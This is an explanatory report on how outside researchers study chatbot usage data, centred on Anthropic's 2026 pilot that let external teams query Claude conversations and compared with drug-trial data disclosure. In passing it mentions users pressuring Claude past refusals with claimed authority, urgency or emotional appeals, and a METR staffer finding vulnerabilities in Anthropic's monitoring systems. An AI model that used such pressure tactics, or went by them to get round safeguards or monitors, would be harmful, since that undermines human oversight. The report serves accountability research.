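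With the full text available, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could also group the conversations by similarity, without a fixed list of topics. They found distinct uses that OpenAI's 24 topics combine. Urdu–English translation was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Health and wellness was the largest in India and Brazil, and current affairs came second in Nigeria. Under OpenAI's scheme, a question about symptoms and a question about religious practice can both count as "practical guidance". Signals users have only the tables, so they cannot separate the two.

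Researchers increasingly study chat histories that users donate. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) obtained histories from users who exercised their rights under European data protection law. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 paid American volunteers, with more than 1.1 million prompts. Donated histories have the advantage of coming from the real product, and they include conversations from before the user had heard of the study. But people know what is in their history when they decide whether to donate it, and someone who has used ChatGPT to write threats has good reason to decline. Donations are therefore better for studying work and homework than for studying abuse.

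Roy Chowdhury and Garimella are releasing their prompts, the label for each conversation and their aggregate tables. They also promise academics controlled access to the conversations, with identifying details removed. Another team could then reproduce their results or reanalyse the data, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases do not allow.

### The AI Observatory and the conversations that a work index leaves out

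Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, led the AI Observatory, which opened in August 2026. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it combines seven datasets that earlier researchers collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. The datasets contain 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The average is about 470 conversations per model, which is enough to describe the whole collection but a small sample for checking a claim about any one product.

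The donation studies provide an independent check on ChatGPT usage, so Reuel's statement to Guo that there was "no independent source to corroborate" what the companies publish is too strong for ChatGPT. The Observatory mainly criticizes Anthropic for the conversations its method leaves out. According to secondary accounts of the results, when the team applied that method to its own set of conversations, it excluded 48% of them as unrelated to work. Those accounts also report that sensitive material was far more common in the excluded conversations. Harassment and hate appeared in 27.5% of them, against a comparison figure of 5.66%, and sexual content in 16.7%, against 2.4%.

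The comparison figures cannot describe the whole collection. If 27.5% of the discarded 48% contain harassment or hate, those conversations alone make up 13.2% of the total, which is already more than 5.66%. The same applies to sexual content, where the discarded part contributes 8.0% of the total. The natural reading is that 5.66% and 2.4% are the rates among the 52% of conversations that the method keeps. The overall rates are then:

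- harassment and hate: 0.48 × 27.5% + 0.52 × 5.66% = 16.1%
- sexual content: 0.48 × 16.7% + 0.52 × 2.4% = 9.3%

On this reading, harassment and hate are nearly three times as common in the full set of conversations as in the retained ones, and sexual content is nearly four times as common. More than four fifths of the conversations with either kind of material are not retained. From the retained conversations alone, a reader could have worked out only that the overall rate of harassment and hate lay between 2.9% and 50.9%.

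Anthropic can reasonably reply that the Economic Index measures which occupational tasks people bring to Claude, so it has to exclude conversations that aren't occupational tasks, such as poems or quarrels with the chatbot. Readers go wrong when they take the Index as a description of AI use in general, or assume there is little harassment because the Index doesn't report on it.

Later editions also report personal use and coursework, so the criticism applies most to the early ones. Even so, neither the figure for personal conversations nor any other measure Anthropic has added shows how many of those conversations are abusive.

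The Observatory's rates also may not hold for Claude or any other commercial product, because estimates of harmful content vary widely between public collections. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, the free-chatbot dataset, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people try out and compare models, and 2.9% in *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of publicly shared conversations. These are shares of single messages, so they should be lower than the Observatory's shares of whole conversations. Since rates differ this much between datasets, the Observatory's overall rates must depend on how much each of its seven datasets contributed. The finding that non-work conversations contain more sensitive material is more likely to apply to Claude than the figure of 16.1%.

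### What WildChat and ShareChat can establish

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected the WildChat dataset through a free chatbot that they hosted on the website Hugging Face and that ran on OpenAI's models. The first release held 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Both predate most models people use now.

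Evidence is mixed on the common objection that WildChat's users are more casual than ordinary customers. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and sorted smaller samples from four other countries into work and non-work. Most conversations were for work in four of the five countries.

| Conversations | Share for work |
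|---|---|
| Donated ChatGPT histories, four countries | 20.8% |
| ChatGPT consumer plans, June 2025 (OpenAI's study) | 27% |
| ChatGPT worldwide (OpenAI's Signals) | 37.3% |
| WildChat, United Kingdom | 40.9% |
| WildChat, United States | 51.0% |
| WildChat, Canada | 53.0% |
| WildChat, Australia | 61.1% |
| WildChat, China | 83.8% |

Some of this spread comes from definitions. Ma and colleagues describe work as including academic activity, while the donation study counted coursework separately. Counting coursework as work would raise the donors' work share from 20.8% to 40.4%, about the same as in the British WildChat sample. OpenAI's own two figures are ten points apart, so whether an outside dataset appears to agree with the company also depends on which figure is used for comparison.

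Much of the rest probably comes from who uses WildChat and how they use it. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which they could access because both worked on the study at Microsoft. WildChat's users resembled the most active Copilot users, who bring more complex and professional tasks. Over the study period, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of conversations in Copilot and from 32% to 17% in WildChat. Requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12% in Copilot and from 23% to 55% in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson released their code and their labels for WildChat, but the Copilot conversations remain private, so outsiders can check only the WildChat half of the comparison.

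Hicke and Tomlinson also found that some WildChat "users" were probably not people chatting. Later in the dataset, daily conversation counts spike sharply because of large batches of identically worded prompts for jobs such as translation. Somebody was apparently using the free service as an API. They therefore excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. They also removed 3,099 internet addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks or had unusually heavy traffic. These addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the dataset.

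This casts doubt on one of the Australian findings. Ma and colleagues report that self-expression stayed mostly below 10% of conversations until late 2024 and then climbed to 60% by June 2025. They suggest users were becoming more comfortable with personal topics. But the whole rise falls in the period that Hicke and Tomlinson discarded, and the category includes greetings and small talk, which averaged barely more than one exchange per conversation. A few scripts or very heavy users could produce the same pattern. The mix of languages is also suspicious, because Persian accounted for 11.3% of the "Australian" conversations, twice as much as Chinese, although far more Australians speak Chinese at home. The donation study also found a rise in expressing, but its evidence is considerably stronger because it could follow the same people over time.

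In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from the first release of WildChat and found that over a third involved fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Because they had the text of the conversations, they could also see how people used the chatbot for fiction. One user asked for more than 30 versions of a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, changing a detail or two each time. Gupta and colleagues call such people "infinite story demanders". A company's table of percentages would not have revealed this behaviour, and one well-documented user is enough to establish that it exists.

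A third of WildChat's English conversations involve fiction, but the share across all ChatGPT conversations could differ. Gupta and colleagues found that very active users produced a disproportionate amount of the fiction, so the share of users who write it may be far smaller than the share of conversations. In the Australian sample, where each conversation received a single label, fiction writing accounted for only 8.5%. Because so much of WildChat is fiction, the tasks of other occupations make up a smaller share of it. The low figure that *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* obtained from WildChat is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's estimate of how many occupations use AI heavily.

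Reweighting a public dataset to match ChatGPT's mix of topics may not be enough to make the two comparable, based on results in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026). Suh and Chang trained a program to guess which of seven public datasets an English conversation came from, using only the user's messages, with telltale marks such as privacy tags removed. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. They then took pairs of datasets and selected conversations so that both had the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-up patterns and lengths, mostly using the Observatory's categories. The program still picked the right source 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The datasets therefore differ in ways that the usual categories don't capture. Suh and Chang do not show that these differences would distort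 any particular percentage, but an analyst who reweights by topic cannot assume that they wouldn't.

ShareChat has a different bias because it contains conversations that users chose to make public. Yan and colleagues searched internet archives for links to these conversations and collected 142,808 of them from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The users did not know that researchers would study their conversations, so they had no reason to behave well for an experiment. But people share what they find impressive, funny or useful, and rarely publish an embarrassing medical question. Comparing ShareChat with WildChat does not isolate this effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both, warns that differences between them reflect geography and model versions as well as the method of collection.

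Age is a problem for all the public collections. *sharetrawl* (2026), an extension of ShareChat updated weekly and containing 244,484 conversations, reports that public datasets usually lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months and that some remove harmful output before release. Frequent updates reduce the lag but do not make shared conversations more typical of private ones.

Outsiders have very little data on Claude. Only 946 of ShareChat's 142,808 conversations came from Claude, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* dropped the Claude conversations in its copy because their format did not fit the rest. WildChat contains none, since it offered only OpenAI's models. Researchers still depend on Anthropic to learn how often Claude's users ask for something or how Claude responds.

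## Outside researchers put questions to Claude's usage data

In August 2026 Anthropic published the first results of a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote their own questions about Claude conversations and Anthropic ran the analyses. Anthropic (2026) believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, had recommended that AI companies pilot larger data-sharing programmes with researchers. Claude was a good place to start because the public collections contain so few of its conversations.

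### Who decided what

The partners were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to deal with the problems of a pilot. Work began in February 2026.

| Step | What the researchers decided | What Anthropic decided |
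|---|---|---|
| Choice of partners | Whether to take part | Whom to work with |
| Agreement | Whether to accept the terms | The draft terms |
| Question design | What to ask and how to word it | Whether a proposal carried legal risk |
| Trial run on WildChat | What to revise afterwards | – |
| Legal and privacy review | – | Whether the final questions could run |
| Full run | – | Products, plans and dates to sample |
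| Review of outputs | – | Which results to alter or remove |
| Analysis, about 60 days | Methods and conclusions | – |
| Review of drafts | What to publish | Which corrections to request |

The agreements let Anthropic review the work for accuracy, for risks to user privacy, and for information that was confidential to the company or could help people break its usage policies. Anthropic had no other say in the content, and the researchers could publish findings inconvenient to the company. Its staff helped the teams put their questions into a form the system could run. The company says this help was technical and that it did not steer the questions towards flattering results.

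Anthropic's own researchers reword a question many times over several weeks as they see the results. Outside researchers could not do this with Claude conversations, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so the trial run mattered more for them. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check whether the model had answered correctly, and then had one last chance to revise the questions.

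Anthropic then ran the Stanford and Oxford questions on about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each, and METR's questions on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. All the conversations were from April and May 2026 and came from users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. The Claude Code sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic paid for all the runs.

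Each team had its own sample and asked new questions. Nobody reran any of Anthropic's published analyses on the original conversations, so the pilot did not include a reanalysis in the strict sense. Anthropic later released the outputs the teams had received, which come to 2,077 rows according to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an article by the privacy software company Captain Compliance.

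### What the Stanford team found

The only finished paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is from Stanford and covers 249,834 conversations from April 25 to May 9. Claude rated the stakes of each conversation's task by whether the user could undo the result, who would see it and how much harm a mistake would do. It labeled 44% of tasks "consequential" and another 12% "high stakes". Legal and financial guidance had the largest high-stakes share, at about 24%.

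Anthropic summarised this as over half of Claude conversations involving consequential tasks. But the 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is 0.56 × 0.66, or about 37%. The paper also reports high-stakes tasks, identified through a separate question, in 19,447 conversations. That is 7.8% of the total and close to 12% of the assessable ones (0.12 × 0.66 = 7.9%), which supports this reading. Benzinga's news story (2026) repeated "more than half" and credited the research to Anthropic, while Captain Compliance correctly limited the figure to conversations with actionable tasks.

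"Consequential" is also a broad category. Shao and colleagues published the exact prompt they gave the model, and its examples of consequential tasks include a client email that needs careful phrasing, a guide for new employees and a quarterly report to management. Many office workers produce such things every week. The rating describes the task, not whether the user relied on Claude's answer.

On a five-step scale of human control, 72% of conversations were classed as the person leading and the AI assisting. Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2% of conversations, but in 58.7% of those about slide decks. Users reworked Claude's output more often than they used it unchanged, and the rate of unchanged use was 21% for the lowest-stakes tasks and 13% for the highest.

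In the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic had classed 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automation, more than twice the share in which the AI was in charge on the Stanford scale. Use may have changed between November and April, but the different definitions probably explain more of the gap. A person who writes detailed instructions and accepts the result could count as automating a task under Anthropic's definition and as leading the work under Stanford's. Neither classification is wrong, but a reader who had seen only Anthropic's would not have known how much the result depended on the definitions.

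Shao and colleagues also report that Claude taught the user something in 67% of the 175,000 conversations in which the user was trying to learn, and in 47% of the whole sample. Teaching was about equally common in the 19 countries they compared. But users in countries that scored higher on an index of government readiness for AI more often sought to understand the answer (a correlation of 0.54, p = 0.018) and less often used it directly (−0.46, p = 0.049). The researchers suggest that AI could therefore widen existing inequalities. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested three correlations and neither p-value is below 0.017, the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by three.

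Almost half of the conversations (49.7%) contained "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user down. Shao and colleagues traced 38.6% of these cases to the model, 19.4% to the user, and 42.0% to a combination of the two, in which a vague request led the model to make a mistake. Users tried to fix the problem 78.7% of the time. Asking a clarifying question or correcting the misunderstanding usually helped, while rewording the request worked less well.

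The team could do little to check whether Claude classified any of this correctly. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until all ten matched. Because they had fitted the wording to those ten conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence that the model would label others correctly. They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. This can reveal a question that the model always answers the same way, but a model that assigned labels at random would also pass. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels against Claude.ai conversations.

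### Two studies still in progress

In early December 2026, more than three months after the announcement, Anthropic's page still described the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, had no paper from the pilot in late November. The public information about the Oxford and METR findings comes from Anthropic's summary and the released tables.

The Oxford team is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, users tended to be in a more positive mood when Claude was warm, to push back when it refused or disagreed, and to engage more intellectually when it behaved eccentrically. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another much as they were in a separate study of ordinary internet browsing.

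A refusal may anger a user, but an angry user may also provoke a refusal, so the direction of cause is unclear. The measurement could also create a correlation by itself, because Claude judged both the user's mood and the assistant's behaviour from the same text, and a friendly tone on one side could raise both ratings. Anthropic's original accuracy tests did not cover some questions, including those about users' emotions.

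METR wants to know how much time coding agents save, but experiments on this have become difficult. In February, METR (2026) reported that more and more developers were declining to join its trial because they did not want to work without AI, so the measured benefit was probably too small. That month METR (2026) also described an alternative, in which a model reads Claude Code transcripts and estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The transcripts came from seven METR staff, and the estimates could be checked against only 34 known answers.

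The pilot let METR try this approach on a far larger group of users. Anthropic picked a sampling period that included the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare use before and after it. The preliminary finding is that newer models save considerably more time. METR also compared Claude's estimates with the times developers had taken in an earlier study and found a correlation, though Anthropic's summary does not give its size.

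A correlation between Claude's time estimates and the real times does not establish how large the savings are. If Claude estimated double the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimated speed-up would be twice the true one. That error would not affect the comparison between models, because it would inflate both sides equally. The comparison could still be wrong if the tasks changed, for example if users gave the new model harder jobs whose length Claude overestimates more. Transcripts also omit the work people do without AI, so the saving on recorded tasks will usually exceed the gain across a whole job.

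METR's project overlaps with *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, in which Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so METR could reach a different conclusion from similar data. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economics team during the pilot and thinks both projects improved as a result. The contact may well have helped, but any agreement between the two studies will be less convincing than if the teams had worked separately.

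### What Anthropic withheld

Before the teams saw any results, Anthropic's staff read every group the system had formed from open-ended answers. They altered or removed a few in each study.

| Study | Groups altered or removed | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic's rule on misuse was to share what users had attempted but withhold how they had got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a brief reason for each change. Some fairly frank material remained, including a group in the Stanford paper that describes users who claimed authority, invoked urgency or applied emotional pressure to push Claude past a refusal.

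Because Anthropic disclosed the size of these removals, readers can calculate how much they might distort a result. Shao and colleagues attribute 0.6% of the conversations with friction to users with adversarial intent, a figure that this kind of removal is especially likely to affect. If Anthropic withheld 4.28% of those conversations, the worst-case range given earlier runs from 0.57% (0.6% × 0.9572) to 4.85% (0.57% + 4.28%). The upper limit is eight times the published figure, and the true share is near that limit if the missing groups all describe ways around safeguards. The removal has little effect on the figure for a common category. The 42.0% of friction that they attribute to both user and model could be anywhere from 40.2% to 44.5%.

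The 4.28% covers all the Stanford team's open-ended questions together, so some questions may have lost more than that and others less. But Anthropic altered the wording of some groups rather than removing them, and those may still count towards the totals. Separate figures for removals and alterations on each question would give readers an exact limit on how much each one lost.

The two accounts of the removal also disagree. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies, and that they calculated all their statistics from the rest. If so, every percentage in the paper excludes some misuse. Anthropic describes a narrower step that affected only groups of open-ended answers, and adds that it shared most of the groups describing misuse. The numbers fit Anthropic's version better. The paper's 249,834 conversations are just 166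 short of 250,000, whereas a sample that had lost 4.28% would have started at about 261,000.

Anthropic also removed one Oxford question and left it out of the percentages in the table, because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. That is plausible given the weaknesses of the method, but Anthropic decided this after seeing the results and does not reveal what the question was. Other researchers therefore cannot judge whether the answers were misleading or merely surprising.

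Excluding Team, Enterprise and API customers could distort the results far more than any of these removals. Anthropic has not published how many conversations those customers have, so outsiders cannot calculate a limit on the error. If the consumer plans accounted for half of all conversations, the worst-case range for any percentage would be 50 points wide. Businesses also use Claude differently, with much more automation through the API, so the Stanford finding that people usually lead the work may not hold for them. The Economic Index shows that Anthropic's system can process API records, but the company does not explain why the pilot left them out. Its contracts with business customers may be one reason.

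The same difficulty affects METR's sample, but less severely. People who refuse to let Anthropic train on their data may work on more sensitive or valuable code, and nobody outside the company knows how many people refuse. The Stanford sample excludes Claude Code and Cowork, although Shao and colleagues note that such agents account for a large and growing share of AI use at work.

### What the tool can and cannot measure

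Anthropic's written guidance to its partners on interpreting the results is unusually blunt about the method's faults. Claude will find a criticism whenever a question demands one, and will also invent answers to neutral questions. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude infers that someone who wanted book recommendations must dislike running because reading is stationary. Anthropic advises researchers to offer an option such as "nothing notable", or to filter the conversations first with a separate classifier.

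The labels also tend to exaggerate harm, because Claude's tendency to criticise adds to the bias in the naming prompt. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence". Labels also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a group, so they can sound worse than a typical conversation in it.

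The sizes of the groups are unreliable too, since the boundaries change from one run to the next. The algorithm can put unrelated behaviours together, or split one topic among several groups because Claude phrased its summaries differently. The system also merges groups that are too small to release. For these reasons Anthropic strongly recommends against using the groups to measure how often a behaviour occurs, and advises researchers to use multiple-choice questions instead.

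By this standard, the Stanford results on stakes, human control and teaching are more reliable than the others because they come from multiple-choice questions. The breakdown of who caused the friction, and the share of users who tried to fix it, come from groups of open-ended answers.

Anthropic found that even some multiple-choice questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. The outside researchers could not see the conversations to find out what had gone wrong.

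An overseer who wants to know how common a harm is therefore has a problem, which a little algebra makes clearer. Let t be the true share of harmful conversations, s the fraction of these that the classifier catches, and e the fraction of harmless conversations it flags by mistake. The measured share is

m = st + e(1 − t), so t = (m − e) / (s − e).

Suppose a question flags 3% of conversations and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The true share of harmful conversations is 3.3% if the question never flags a harmless one, but only 1.1% if it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Outsiders in the pilot could not measure either error rate on Claude's traffic, so they could not have told which figure was right.

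Changes are easier to measure than levels. Suppose the flagged share rises from 3% to 5% after Anthropic releases a new model. The true share has risen by 2.2 percentage points if there are no false alarms and by 2.3 if the false-alarm rate is 2%. These figures are close because the errors mostly cancel out when one share is subtracted from the other. This works only if the error rates stay constant, and a new model that writes in a different style could change them. Even so, query access could help outsiders notice that a problem is getting worse when they cannot tell how large it is. The pilot's samples all came from April and May 2026, so most of the pilot could not show change over time, although METR's before-and-after comparison uses similar logic.

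The groups are also somewhat useful as leads. If a label describes an unexpected form of misuse, an overseer has reason to press the company about it and ask for a properly tested count. Anthropic already uses groups this way internally, passing grouped data on violations to its safeguards team. To turn a lead into a reliable estimate, someone would have to read a random sample of the real conversations and measure the error rates. The pilot's rules don't allow the outside researchers to do this.

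### The privacy test

Anthropic cites privacy as its main reason for keeping outsiders away from the conversations. It commissioned the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to test whether even the grouped results could expose anyone, and gave the lab the data it planned to publish. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to identify users or otherwise break the protections.

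Anthropic decided in advance that the system would fail the test if the testers could link a named person to a conversation, infer something sensitive about that person, or expose a small group or an organisation. The testers knew how the system worked and could use any public information, including other datasets. This follows the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder" test, in which the hypothetical intruder is competent and determined to identify someone.

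The Imperial team did not identify anyone, but it connected one group of conversations with a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to reword its descriptions and substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group.

The result is good evidence that a capable outsider could not easily identify people from these particular tables. The testers worked from the release after Anthropic had made its removals, so they did not test how well the company protects the conversations themselves. The planned remedy will also make oversight harder, because higher minimums will hide more of the rare misuse.

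Privacy also limits follow-up work. Anthropic thinks it would be hard to identify someone by combining results from different studies, because each study uses a new sample and time window. It would have to reconsider that risk if several teams studied the same sample, which a strict reanalysis requires. It would also have to do so if a study followed the same users over time, as some of the most informative studies of how AI changes people's habits would need to.

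### How independent the researchers were

The researchers chose their questions, drew their own conclusions and did not need Anthropic's approval to publish. They had much more freedom than the two academics who worked on OpenAI's enterprise report as paid contractors. A grant from Stanford's AI institute supported the Stanford work. Anthropic reviewed the drafts for accuracy and asked for some corrections to the descriptions of its system. It evidently did not rewrite the Stanford paper to match its own account, since the two still differ on what the company removed.

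But Anthropic held the data, ran the queries, paid for the runs and selected partners it already knew. A researcher who suspected that a result was wrong, or that Anthropic had removed too much, could complain but had no way to inspect the data. Researchers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody asks them to. There is no sign that this affected the pilot, but the results so far are mostly comfortable for Anthropic, so the promise that partners may publish inconvenient findings has not been seriously tested.

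In its other work, METR has had repeated access to Anthropic and has still reported problems. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of the company's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

The terms of access can still determine how much evidence reaches the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended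 on the redacted material.

The usage pilot gave Anthropic narrower rights, but they included protecting "confidential information", which could cover a lot if a study touched on something commercially sensitive. The removals in the pilot may have been small as much because of the topics chosen as because of the wording of the agreements. A study of how often Claude's safeguards fail, or of what its largest business customers do with it, would be a much harder test of those agreements.

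Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not committed to a larger programme. It has published a form where researchers can describe studies they would like to do, and it will decide how many to support.

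## Antidepressants and Tamiflu: trials that were never published in full

Anthropic told its research partners how much it had removed from their results. For a long time, doctors who read medical journals had no figure for how much was left out of the published results of drug trials. The company that pays for a trial, called its sponsor, usually holds the data and strongly influences whether the results are published. But sponsors also have to send results to drug regulators, and outsiders eventually used the regulators' files to measure what was missing from the journals.

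### The regulator's list of antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, stating the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance. It later submits the results of that analysis and the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. The company therefore cannot drop a trial that went badly or choose a more flattering outcome after seeing the results.

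Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with the journals. Turner was a former medical reviewer at the FDA. The team used the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 placebo-controlled trials and 12,564 patients. Some of the reviews were on the FDA's website, and colleagues had obtained the rest through freedom of information requests. The team looked for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the sponsor, eventually by certified letter. The sponsors had no say in which trials the team compared and could not stop it from publishing.

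| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 antidepressant trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Sponsors or journals had left 23 trials (31%) unpublished, and 11 more were published as positive although the FDA had not judged them so. In each of the 11, the drug had failed to beat placebo on the outcome chosen in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than a favourable one.

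Even an article that reported a negative result honestly could have a misleading abstract. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 antidepressant trials. Of the 15 negative trials that were published as negative, five had abstracts that still concluded the treatment was effective.

The FDA's complete list gave Turner and colleagues the total number of trials, 74, but they needed more than the total. If a reader had known only that 51 of the 74 trials were published and that 94% of those looked positive, the worst-case formula for selective release would have put the true share of positive trials between 65% and 96%. The FDA's figure of 51% is outside that range because the formula assumes the published results are correct, and 11 of them were wrong. Correcting those 11 lowers the number of published successes to 37 and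 changes the range to 50% to 81%, which includes the FDA's figure.

The missing and altered results made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effect size, which is the difference between the average results on drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data for all 74 trials, so the published figure was 32% higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The FDA's data for the published trials alone gave 0.37, so leaving trials out accounts for about 0.06 of the gap and the way articles reported the remaining trials accounts for about 0.04. Each of the 12 drugs still outperformed placebo when the team pooled that drug's trials.

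### Why the journals gave no warning

The best-known way to look for missing trials using only the published ones is the funnel plot, which charts each trial's result against its precision. Small trials should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that disappointing trials went unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes funnel plots of the published data for the same 12 drugs. None looked lopsided, although nearly a third of the trials were missing. One likely reason is that the missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

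Researchers also cannot apply a standard correction to the published figures. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made the same comparison for schizophrenia drugs and found much less distortion. Four of 24 trials were unpublished, and the journals' effect size was only slightly higher than the FDA's, a difference that could have been due to chance. A researcher who assumed that journals always inflate effects by a third would have underestimated the effects of these drugs.

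Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had not submitted the missing articles or journals had rejected them. They also left out articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in those articles. They studied only whether the drugs worked, so their results don't show how completely the journals reported side effects.

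### The long effort to obtain Tamiflu's trial reports

Outsiders had to work out which trials of Tamiflu, Roche's flu drug, existed and then persuade someone to hand over the reports. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug before the 2009 flu pandemic, and its health officials expected the drug to keep people out of hospital and save lives.

*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most claims that Tamiflu reduces complications to a single pooled analysis from 2003. The analysis, which Roche supported, combined ten Roche trials, most of which had not been published in full in any journal. The FDA knew of the same trials but concluded that they had not shown a reduction in complications, and it required Roche to say so on the label. Other American health agencies, and regulators in Europe and Australia, continued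 to say that the drug reduced complications.

Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar were updating a review of flu drugs for Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence. They wanted the clinical study reports that sponsors prepare for regulators. These internal documents can run to thousands of pages and include the trial's protocol, analysis plan and detailed tables. The German agency IQWiG, which assesses medical treatments, checked whether study reports, journal articles and trial register entries gave complete information on 12 items, such as how patients were randomised and what side effects they had. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, the study reports were complete on 90% of items, compared with 46% for journal articles and 51% for register entries.

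In October 2009 Roche refused the Cochrane team's request because another group was starting a similar analysis. It also offered a confidentiality agreement, but the team declined to sign because the terms would have kept both the data and the agreement's existence secret. That December, after the team published doubts in the medical journal BMJ about the evidence on complications, Roche publicly promised full reports on the ten trials within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, but left out the full protocols and the record of changes to them. Over the following year and a half, Roche gave patient confidentiality, intellectual property and doubts about the reviewers' independence as reasons for not sending more. In April 2011 it told the reviewers that they already had all the detail they needed.

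This account comes from one side of the dispute, though it quotes Roche's letters at length. Some of Roche's concerns were reasonable. Trial reports can contain information about patients, and members of the team had already criticised Tamiflu in print and were copying journalists into their emails. Roche also asked to see the team's analysis plan, which Doshi and colleagues agree was a fair request. The team sent it in December 2010 and still did not get the reports. Confidentiality was a weak reason for withholding protocols, which describe how a trial will run and contain no patient records.

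The team had more success with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which approves drugs for the European Union. In 2011 the agency released tens of thousands of pages in response to a freedom of information request. But it did not hold full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them. A regulator's files can be incomplete if it does not request every report, and the remaining Tamiflu reports had to come from Roche.

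### Two reanalyses of the Tamiflu trials

The team published its results in April 2014, more than four years after Roche's promise. By then it had study reports from Roche and the EMA on 83 Tamiflu trials, and it included 20 trials in its main analysis, according to *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014). (Oseltamivir is Tamiflu's generic name.) Roche rejected the team's conclusions and stood by its own data.

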